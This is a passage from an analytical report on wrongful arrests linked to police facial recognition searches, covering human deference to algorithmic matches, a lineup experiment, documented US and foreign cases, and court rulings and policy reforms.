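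A computer's ranking can sway professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which Dror and colleagues secretly shuffled the lists a fingerprint system gave examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

Some protections would be easy to add. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores and criminal histories, shuffling the candidates, and having a second reviewer decide without knowing the first one's answer. Police could also add faces of people known to be innocent, such as people who had died before the crime. At present, a reviewer who picks an innocent stranger may never find out, but picking one of these faces would reveal the mistake at once.

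### From a lead to an arrest

After the review, a detective is supposed to look for evidence that does not depend on the match. The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

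The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, not arrests, so it does not mean that police skipped corroboration in two thirds of cases. The departments were also not a random sample. An uncorroborated arrest is not necessarily wrongful. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested people in four such cases. By the time of the investigation, one person had pleaded guilty and the others' cases were pending. The finding does show that written policies against uncorroborated arrests often fail to prevent them.

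Some officers wrote about the results as if they were proof. One report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said the software had been used to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. Other departments told The Washington Post that officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person. The prosecutor in Florence defended this, saying officers must be allowed to use "common sense and available methods".

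An officer who checks the photographs may catch an obvious error but adds little independent evidence, because the software has already compared the same two faces. The research on reviewers also suggests that people often get such comparisons wrong. An alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint can contradict the match because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like. The Washington Post concluded that basic checks, such as comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of the eight wrongly arrested people it knew of.

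Such checks also catch mistakes unrelated to the algorithm. In one Miami case, the software correctly identified the man in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer.

### The witness and the lookalike

Detectives often ask a witness to corroborate a match, and sometimes they do it very badly. New York officers once texted a witness a single facial recognition result with the words "Is this the guy…?" and made an arrest when the witness said yes. A proper photo lineup is meant to prevent this by placing the suspect among five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. A witness who is guessing will usually pick a filler, which exposes the guess and protects the suspect.

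Argueta and colleagues tested whether that protection holds when the suspect is found through facial recognition. They recruited 104 people at the University of Notre Dame and used mugshots from the MORPH collection. Participants studied a photograph of a "culprit", then sorted eight more pictures into those that showed him and those that didn't. They could not go on until they had sorted all eight correctly, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they viewed a six-person lineup one face at a time and said whether each was the culprit. Each participant did this for six culprits.

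For each culprit, the researchers ran a face recognition program on galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, from which they had removed all pictures of him. They put the top-ranked wrong face from each gallery into a separate lineup with the same five fillers. A fourth lineup contained the real culprit. The program's average similarity score for the culprit and the wrong face was 0.18 with the smallest gallery, 0.25 with the middle one and 0.41 with the largest. The table shows whom participants chose and, when they chose someone, how confident they were on a scale of 1 to 10.

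| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Closest wrong face from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Closest wrong face from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Closest wrong face from about 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

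With the largest gallery, participants identified the innocent suspect more than twice as often, and the fillers no longer protected the suspect adequately. If the suspect had been no more tempting than a filler, the suspect would have received about a sixth of all picks, or 10 percent of the responses in that lineup, but received 20 percent. With the two smaller galleries, participants picked the suspect only slightly more often than the average filler.

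The confidence result is weaker than the result on wrong picks. Participants were significantly more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but not significantly more confident than with the smallest. The averages also combine picks of the suspect with picks of fillers, so they don't measure confidence in the lookalike alone. The evidence is clearer that people who picked someone were more confident when the lineup included the real culprit than when it did not.

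The experiment shows why a witness is poor corroboration for a face match. The software searches thousands of people for the one who looks most like the offender, and the witness then judges the same resemblance. If the software has found an innocent lookalike, the witness will be inclined to pick him for the same reason. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The Washington Post, "Of course they're going to pick him." A detective who treats the match and the identification as separate evidence is therefore counting one resemblance twice.

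An identification is weaker evidence of guilt when the suspect comes from a larger gallery. Participants picked the suspect 55 percent of the time when he was the culprit. They picked an innocent suspect from the smallest gallery 8.2 percent of the time, so a pick was about 6.7 times as likely if the suspect was guilty. With the largest gallery, it was only 2.7 times as likely. If a detective starts out thinking there is an even chance that the suspect is guilty, a pick should raise that to roughly 87 percent with the smallest gallery and 73 percent with the largest. If the starting chance is 1 in 10, a pick should raise it to roughly 43 percent with the smallest gallery and 23 percent with the largest.

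Real galleries are far larger. The one searched in the Williams case held about 49 million photographs, and Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be greater at that scale. They are probably right, but the experiment doesn't show how much greater. Wrong picks hardly increased between 500 and 5,000 images, then more than doubled in the largest gallery. Similarity scores also rose more in the second step, although the gallery grew only about fivefold, compared with tenfold in the first. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve, the first rise should have been larger. Gallery size may not explain the whole jump, because the largest gallery came from a later release of MORPH, and with only eight culprits, a few unusually close lookalikes could have affected the average.

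All the photographs showed African-American men, so race could not interfere with the comparison between galleries. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether Black suspects are at greater risk than white ones. The researchers did not analyse the participants' race either, so the results cannot be used to assess own-race bias. Any racial difference would have to come from another source, such as software that gives Black strangers higher similarity scores.

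The simplest remedy is to require other evidence before the lineup. Guidelines published by the American Psychological Association recommend that police have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before showing their picture to a witness, and Indiana now requires this by law when police find the suspect through facial recognition.

### Deference, haste and resemblance

Nkonde and Benjamin argue that people are slow to challenge a computer's errors because they think computers are objective. The most direct test, an experiment by Howard and colleagues, supports only part of this argument. Volunteers shifted towards the computer's answer, but they shifted just as far towards a human's, even though they said they trusted humans less. People seem to defer to an answer they have already been given, and they may not need to believe that its source is objective.

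Haste is another possible explanation. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a system that was right 92 percent of the time, then gave a final answer. With less time, their first answers were less accurate, and they changed them more often after seeing the verdict.

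But when the system was wrong, its verdict lowered their accuracy at every time limit. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 percent of its starting level with 2 seconds, 45 percent with 5 and 31 percent with 10. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the experiment included only two wrong verdicts at each limit and could easily have missed a real difference. Howard and colleagues set no time limit and still found a strong effect. So people probably defer more when rushed, but they also defer when they have time to look.

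Deferring to the system is often sensible. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system's help raised overall accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, and participants would have done even better by always following it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people who trusted automation more gained more from its help. But people are poor at knowing when to overrule the system. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that participants often failed to correct the system's errors, even on pairs most people found easy, and rejected many of its correct answers.

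This habit is much riskier in a police search than at a border gate. At the gate, most travellers are who they claim to be, and a good system is nearly always right. When police search for someone who is not in the gallery, every face on the candidate list belongs to the wrong person, however good the software is.

Participants in the lineup experiment picked the wrong man because he looked like the right one. Deference and haste don't explain the mistake, because nobody told them that a computer had chosen one of the faces and they took about three minutes per lineup. Telling witnesses to be more sceptical of computers would not solve that problem.

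The evidence is weakest for detectives. Phrases such as "100% match" suggest that some officers trusted the software's result, but a heavy workload or indifference to the suspect could also explain why they skipped the checks. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving detectives case files that differ only in whether the suspect's name came from facial recognition or an anonymous caller, then counting the checks they make before seeking a warrant. Varying the suspect's race as well would show whether they check less carefully when the suspect is Black.

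## Wrongful arrests on record

Police in the United States have arrested at least 16 people since 2019 because facial recognition led them to the wrong person. The public record covers five of these cases from the first photograph to the end of the prosecution. Much of that record comes from lawsuits, so some details are allegations that no court has tested.

### Two arrests in Detroit

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Facial recognition software compared a still from the shop's security video with about 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates. A State Police examiner chose the ninth, an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. A detective then put Williams in a photo lineup, and a security contractor picked him. The contractor had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the video.

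That lineup was unlikely to catch the mistake. A witness from the shop might have remembered the thief's height or voice, but the contractor could only compare the lineup with the video the examiner had already used. In January 2020 officers handcuffed Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours. The Columbus Free Press, an alternative news outlet in Ohio, writes that the computer's result was the only evidence against him, which omits the lineup, though it added almost nothing. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the city later settled his lawsuit.

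Porcha Woodruff's case began with a robbery and carjacking in January 2023. Detroit police ran a still from surveillance video through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff. According to Argueta and colleagues, the lineup used an older driving licence picture of her rather than the booking photograph or her current licence picture, and the victim picked it.

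Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February and held her for about 11 hours. The victim's description of the offender did not mention a pregnancy. A detective who visited Woodruff before seeking a warrant would have seen the discrepancy at once, but a lineup of faces could not have revealed it. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Woodruff sued. Her lawsuit failed, though the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes the judge as writing in August 2025 that facial recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable".

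### Eight inches too tall

Trevis Williams came under suspicion after a man exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan in February 2025. The New York police ran a grainy still from a security camera through facial recognition software. The software searches arrest and parole photographs, so it could find Williams only because he had earlier contact with the justice system. It returned several candidates, a detective put Williams in a photo lineup, and the woman picked him.

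Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who keep the most complete list of such cases. Photographs of faces don't show either difference. Police normally record height and weight when they book someone, so the detective could probably have ruled Williams out by checking the records. His phone's location data also put him miles away. Police arrested him in April 2025 and held him for more than two days. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

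### Faces on false identity cards

In April 2025 a Jacksonville man told police that a car he had bought from someone he met outside a supermarket had turned out to be stolen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search using surveillance video and a picture from a false Georgia identity card, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. The software returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, with a score of 85 percent. News reports do not name the gallery of photos it searched. Richardson says he had never been to Florida, so a gallery of only Florida licences and mugshots probably would not have included him.

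The buyer and the buyer's brother, who had also been at the sale, each picked Richardson from a photo lineup. The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that each had spent about 30 minutes with the seller and that it was "incorrect to assume" that facial recognition had been the deciding factor.

This is a better defence than most police forces could offer, because half an hour is a long time to see someone face to face and two people agreed. But the resemblance that put Richardson in the lineup could have misled both witnesses. Neither identification settled the simpler question of whether he had been in Florida. His timecards showed that he had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away.

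Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about something else. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and about 50 more in Jacksonville, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after his lawyer gave them the timecards.

The case of Angela Lipps also involved a fake card. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Investigators ran a facial recognition search that returned the name of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that the probe image was the photograph on the fake card, and that a Fargo detective concealed this when seeking charges. She also alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and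 did not fit the description of the woman in the bank videos, and that police in neighbouring West Fargo thought the result was too weak to support charges.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she had never been. The jail released her on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been more than 1,200 miles from the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million lawsuit* (2026). She is suing the city and the detective.

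Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, also searched with a photograph from a false licence before they arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019. Such a photograph is usually sharper than a security still, which should help the software. But it may show someone other than the person who carried the licence, in which case even a flawless search would lead police to the wrong person. A detective would need to confirm that the licence and the video show the same person before running the search.

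### The other cases on the ACLU's list

The table covers eight more people. Its details come mainly from Yu and Wessler and from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the ACLU filed on behalf of Robert Dillon.

| Person | Police behind the case | Arrested | What followed the match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | An officer compared the pictures. Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results. | 10 days |
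| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | A witness picked him from a lineup. His heavily tattooed arms did not fit the suspect. | 3 days |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | June 2021 | Detectives compared the pictures. | 6 months |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | A witness picked him from a lineup. | More than a year |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 | An officer identified him from a picture. | 9 days |
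| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 | Police apparently did not check whether he had been in Louisiana. | About 6 days |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | September 2023 | An officer relied on a casino's "100 percent match". | 12 hours |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | August 2024 | A restaurant employee picked him from a lineup. | One night |

The last two people on the list are Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, arrested in Phoenix in October 2024, and Beau Burgess, arrested in Orlando in August 2025. Burgess faced fraud and theft charges, according to Ban the Cams' *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026).

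Dillon's case differs from the others because the police made a useful check and then, according to the complaint, ignored it. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search on grainy stills, which returned Dillon as a match with a score of 93 percent. The investigating officer looked for Dillon's vehicles in a database of number plates recorded by roadside cameras and found no record of them near the restaurant around the time of the crime. An employee had called the suspect a "regular", although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The officer put neither fact in the warrant application.

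Police have replied that two witnesses picked Dillon, Biometric Update reports. The ACLU says a witness who picked him had not seen the crime. Both accounts could be true, since staff may have recognised a customer without seeing what that customer did.

The agencies involved don't agree on what a score means. Jacksonville's sheriff calls it "a probability rating" of how similar the patterns in two photographs are. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the statewide system used in Dillon's case, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest*, 2026). It blames any officer who arrested someone based on a result alone. Its statement fairly describes the written rules, but it also shows how easily the office that supplies the search and the officer who uses it can each leave responsibility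 to the other.

In two of the cases, police did not run the search. Killinger's match came from the casino's cameras. Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR match* that the Innocence Project and the ACLU took up his lawsuit in September 2026.

Kimberlee Williams became a suspect after someone impersonated bank customers in Maryland. A bank investigator sent the impersonator's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and a member of the list replied with Williams's name after a facial recognition search. Nobody has publicly established who ran the search or which gallery they used. The bank told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but it told the other two counties only that she had been "recognized" and was already a suspect in the first.

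Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail, more than three months in one Maryland jail and about two months in another, according to the ACLU of Maryland.

*Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper on how well people recognise blurred faces, argues that critics who blame the technology for such arrests misunderstand its intended role, which is to support an ordinary investigation. In the known cases, police often failed to check alibis or collect important evidence.

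The cases support this, because checking an alibi, taking a measurement or making a phone call would have cleared most of these people. But in more than half of the ACLU's cases, police did follow the software's match with a photo lineup, which looked like ordinary investigation but repeated the software's error. Telling officers to investigate further won't prevent this unless they are also told which kinds of evidence count.

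### How many cases, and of whom

Yu and Wessler listed 14 wrongfully arrested people in April 2026. Richardson's case, reported that June, brought the ACLU's total to 15. The sixteenth is Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky in 2024, whose lawsuit a judge allowed to proceed in November, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

The total depends on definitions. It would fall to 14 without the two cases in which someone other than police ran the search, and rise to 17 with the Miami man whom software correctly identified in footage of the wrong bank customer. The ACLU represents several of the people on its list and campaigns against police use of the technology, so it has a motive to count generously. However, the names, places and dropped charges are easy to check, and the Florida prosecutors who handled Richardson's and Dillon's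 cases agree that facial recognition helped produce the wrong suspect in both.

The first six people whose cases became public, between 2020 and 2023, were all Black: Robert Williams, Oliver, Parks, Reid, Sawyer and Woodruff. In September 2023, Fortune counted at least five Black plaintiffs. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* quotes an Innocence Project count in which six of seven people were Black. When seven cases were known, the ACLU's Wessler wrote that nearly all of those arrested were Black.

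The later cases are more racially mixed. Gatlin, Trevis Williams and Richardson are Black, but Yu and Wessler describe Kimberlee Williams and others on the list as white. At least nine of the 15 people on the ACLU's list are Black, including at least three of the nine whose cases came to light after Woodruff's.

Some of the change comes from the order in which cases became public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, before Sawyer, Reid or Woodruff, but the public heard of her only in 2026. But the change remains when the cases are sorted by date of arrest. Seven of the eight people arrested up to February 2023 were Black, compared with at least two of the seven arrested since then.

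Geography may explain part of this. Three of the early cases came from Detroit, where about three quarters of residents are Black, while later ones came from places such as Reno, Phoenix and Fargo. Better software could also have contributed, as could larger photo databases, which expose more white people to false matches. The cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

Nine Black people among the 15 known cases is still a high proportion. Black people make up about 27 percent of those arrested in the United States. If wrongful arrests after facial recognition followed the same pattern, one would expect about four of the 15 to be Black, and the chance of nine or more would be less than 1 in 100. That calculation treats the known cases as a random sample, which they are not. The better comparison would be with the people police search for, and the New Orleans figures suggest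 that Black people can make up a far larger share of that group than of those arrested.

The list therefore fits the claim that false matches fall more heavily on Black people, but it can't show how much of the disparity comes from the software's errors, from whom police search for, or from which victims find a lawyer. It also shows that white people can spend months in jail because of a false match.

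### Why nobody knows the real number

Police forces do not publish national totals for facial recognition searches, or for the false leads and arrests that follow from them. At least 3,750 state and local agencies report using the technology. Suppose they make 10,000 arrests a year after a search, and 1 percent are of the wrong person. Police would then wrongly arrest 100 people a year, and the public would hear about two or three of them. The public would hear about the same number if the error rate were 0.03 percent and every mistake came to light. The arrest total and both error rates are invented, and the known cases do not show which rate is closer to the truth.

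Many defendants never learn that facial recognition software picked them out. The ACLU's brief in an Ohio case cites a 2024 investigation by The Washington Post. The Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. In the Ohio case, the detective wrote in a search warrant application that police had "received an identification", without mentioning facial recognition. The defence found out only because the prosecutor disclosed it later.

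An innocent person in that position may know that the police made a mistake but not what kind. Woodruff or Richardson would then appear in the record, if at all, as another person whom a witness misidentified.

The list also excludes people who say they were wrongly identified but could not prove it. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives ran a facial recognition search with a poor photograph of someone who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. The software returned Willie Allen Lynch as a low-confidence match, but an analyst sent officers his picture and criminal history. A jury convicted him. Lynch maintained that the match was false, and according to the ACLU he never got enough information about the search to challenge it. Lynch may have been guilty, but an outside observer would have trouble telling his case from a wrongful conviction.

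Innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail would also be missing, as would people whom police question or search but don't arrest. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which proposes ways of tracking harm from AI, treats the ACLU's numbers as a lower bound because they include only cases that reached court or the press.

The dates of the known arrests don't show the trend either, because cases can take years to become public. Gatlin's took more than three years and Kimberlee Williams's almost five, so more arrests from recent years will probably come to light. The ACLU lists two arrests in each year from 2021 to 2024. Use of the technology was growing in that period, and police searches with one company's product doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the steady count may reflect these delays rather than greater care by officers.

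### Misidentifications outside the United States

In the best-known British case, the Metropolitan Police used a live camera to scan passers-by near London Bridge in February 2024. The software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young people away from knife crime, with a man on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and asked for his fingerprints. He showed them identification, and they let him go within about half an hour without arresting him. Thompson has since challenged the force in court.

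An innocent person stopped after a live facial recognition match can show officers that he is not the person they want, because they already know that person's name. Lipps and Richardson never had this chance. In an American search of stored photographs, police are trying to find out a suspect's name, and an innocent person may not hear about the match until officers arrive with a warrant. Even with live recognition, Thompson had to prove who he was because of a computer's mistake, and someone without identification could find this harder.

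British police also search stored photographs, a use closer to the American cases. The Home Office said that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the Police National Database by November 2025. This is encouraging but limited, because it covers only what forces knew and chose to report, and the American cases show that a wrongful arrest can stay hidden for years.

In Buenos Aires in 2019, police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after a live camera at a railway station flagged him. The software had recognised him correctly, but officials had entered his identity number in the list of wanted people instead of that of another man with the same first name and surname. More accurate facial recognition would therefore not have prevented his detention.

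### What police say they gain

Police usually respond to criticism by citing the crimes they have solved. New York's tally of 2,878 arrests and five misidentifications is one example. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Miami police ran about 2,500 searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. The AI Incident Database has catalogued the Post's report.

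The two records look different because the departments counted different things. New York's arrests amounted to 75 percent of its "possible matches", which excluded searches with no useful result, while Miami's amounted to about 7 percent of all searches. Most searches in Miami evidently led to no arrest, as one would hope if most candidates are wrong. Detroit's police chief, who supported using the technology, made a similar point in 2020 with a rough estimate that the software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if officers relied on it alone.

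More than 50 convictions is a real benefit, especially if some were for violent crimes, though convictions can be mistaken. It is harder to say how many depended on the software. In some cases the search may have supplied a name that police would never have found, and in others a fingerprint or an informant might have led them to the same person a day later.

In Miami's figures, only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used facial recognition. Anyone misidentified among the rest would have had little chance of connecting the arrest with the software, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence that police arrested the right people.

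London's results from live facial recognition are easier to believe. More than half of the people arrested were already wanted by the courts, so officers could confirm on the spot that they had the right person. Police would eventually have caught some of them without cameras, but others might have stayed free for years. Searches for missing people carry even less risk of a wrongful arrest. Delhi's police said a 2018 trial identified about 3,000 missing children in four days, although someone still has to confirm each match before a child goes home.

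To measure the benefit of facial recognition properly, a police force would have to record every search and note whether it first produced the suspect's name, what independent evidence followed, and how the case ended. The same records would reveal most of the wrongful arrests.

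## Court rulings, police rules and bans

Congress has not set rules for what American police must do between a facial recognition match and an arrest. Those rules come from city policies, state laws and lawsuits by people police wrongly arrested. Britain relies on general equality and privacy law, while the European Union has a statute that directly regulates police facial recognition.

### From a match to an arrest

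In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 and change its police policies to settle his lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024). The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* describes the result as the strongest such policy in the country. The settlement and the new policies are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The city admitted no liability, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

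Detroit officers may no longer arrest someone, or ask for an arrest warrant, on the basis of a match and a lineup identification alone. They need additional, independent evidence. They also can't hold a photo lineup until a supervisor has confirmed that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. Several of the other rules answer mistakes in earlier cases:

- The witness must have seen the offender in person. The security contractor who picked Williams had only watched the video.
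- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, without mentioning facial recognition.
- The search report must include the probe image before and after any editing. It must also give the date of the matched photograph and the number and dates of any other photographs of that person in the database. If the software picked an old picture and passed over newer ones, the match deserves more suspicion.
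- Police may search only for suspects in homicides, robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults and first-degree home invasions. The theft of watches that led to Williams's arrest would not qualify.

Another rule bars police from putting the photograph returned by the software in a lineup. This probably does little good, because a different photograph of the same person can still resemble the perpetrator, as happened in Porcha Woodruff's case.

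The policy includes no test of whether the software makes more errors on Black faces, although officers must learn in training that it misidentifies people of colour more often. Police must report their searches to a civilian board every week, but the policy does not require them to give the race of the people they searched for.

None of the known wrongful arrests took place in Detroit after the settlement, which is encouraging but weak evidence because such cases can take years to surface. An audit could show more, since the city agreed to check every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors when there was no independent evidence. The audit clause does not require police to tell the people they arrested.

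Detroit says the settlement lets policy keep pace with technology while protecting people's constitutional rights. Williams welcomed the safeguards but told reporters that "what we would like for them to do is not use it at all".

Indiana has made the lineup rule state law. Police who identify a suspect through facial recognition may not conduct a lineup without other evidence to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime, under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

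Argueta and colleagues think a law of this kind might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. They list nine arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person. In Robert Dillon's case, for example, the officer looked for other evidence against him and found none.

But the Indiana section does not say how strong the other evidence must be, so a detective might argue that it is enough for the suspect to live near the shop. It also covers lineups rather than arrests, so an officer who skipped the lineup and sought an arrest warrant on the match alone would not break it, although the warrant might still be unconstitutional.

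The penalty for breaking the rule seems to have weakened as the bill progressed. In February 2025, the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025) reported that a court might suppress the identification, which would keep it out of the trial. A committee version in the Indiana General Assembly's *Indiana 2025 SB0141* (2025) instead lets a defendant use the breach as evidence that the witness was mistaken. The jury still hears the identification, though it may find that evidence persuasive.

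Public defenders and innocence groups testified in favour of the rule, the prosecutors' council stayed neutral, and the Senate committee passed the bill 9–0. The Innocence Project wanted the law to go further. Sanford (2025), in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*, notes that the law does not require lineups to be run by an officer who does not know who the suspect is.

Maryland's 2024 law requires independently obtained evidence in addition to a facial recognition match, but a lineup could arguably meet that requirement. The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to rule this out in their model policy, because a witness can mistake a lookalike found by the software for the culprit.

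### Two rulings on probable cause

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed a crime. Two recent rulings bear on whether a facial recognition match can provide probable cause.

Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. He says that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, relied on a facial recognition match without properly verifying it, although his department's policy treated matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

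In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. As ID Tech reports, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Meredith rejected that defence for now, so an officer's unfamiliarity with a new technology may not be much of an excuse.

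The ruling is limited. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer can later produce evidence that he had other grounds for suspecting Osorio, and can claim immunity again. Other courts may find Meredith's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

A judge had dismissed Woodruff's suit the year before, ruling that her lawyer had not shown that the Detroit officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup, and the officer did not immediately know of anything that would have ruled her out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said investigators should have kept looking, and planned to appeal. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief supporting her that a witness identification based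 solely on a face match is "inherently suggestive".

Together, the two rulings give police a bad incentive. An officer who arrests someone on a match alone risks being sued. Adding a lineup puts the officer in a much stronger position, even though the lineup may only repeat the software's mistake. Detroit and Indiana now forbid this kind of lineup. Michigan and Kentucky fall under the same federal appeals court, which could resolve the problem by deciding how much a lineup adds to a match.

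### Telling judges and defendants

An innocent person can't challenge a facial recognition search that nobody discloses. The best-known American ruling on undisclosed searches comes from the Ohio case in which a detective applied for a warrant without mentioning facial recognition. Clearview AI's software had identified a murder suspect as a Cleveland man named Tolbert. Police used the warrant to search his home and found a gun that they said was the murder weapon.

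The trial judge suppressed evidence police had found because they had not disclosed the facial recognition search, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. The warrant application also did not mention that the software had returned people other than Tolbert, Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that police had not relied on AI alone. The defence replied that police had no DNA, witnesses or phone data placing Tolbert at the crime.

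The ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief* supports the trial judge and cites Clearview's own disclaimer about its results. Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) reports that defence lawyers still hoped in June 2026 that the case would force police to be more open.

Suppressing the evidence could let a murderer go free, because the gun may be what police say it is. But a judge who does not know about a match can't ask how poor the picture was or who else the software returned. Police could avoid the dilemma by disclosing the match and these details in the warrant application, which would weaken it very little if the rest of their evidence is good.

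Appeal courts have disagreed about what defendants may see. A Florida court ruled in 2018 that Willie Allen Lynch, the defendant in a drug case, had no right to a new trial over the undisclosed photographs of other candidates, because he could not show that any of them resembled him. This was hard to show without seeing the photographs. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the software, including its error rates, and about the search that had produced his name.

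The Florida approach protects police from requests for material that may turn out to be irrelevant. The New Jersey approach is better for finding errors, because an outsider can assess a match only by looking at the other possible matches.

Disclosure still depends on what officers choose to report. In November 2026 Dillon's lawyers proposed an amended complaint that alleges further omissions. They say police never showed the judge facial recognition results that contradicted the match, according to *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026). A rule that requires officers to disclose "the match" would not necessarily reveal a search that failed to produce one, so the rule would have to cover every search in the case.

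### Britain's duty to check for bias

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its live cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three points. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate as a result. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

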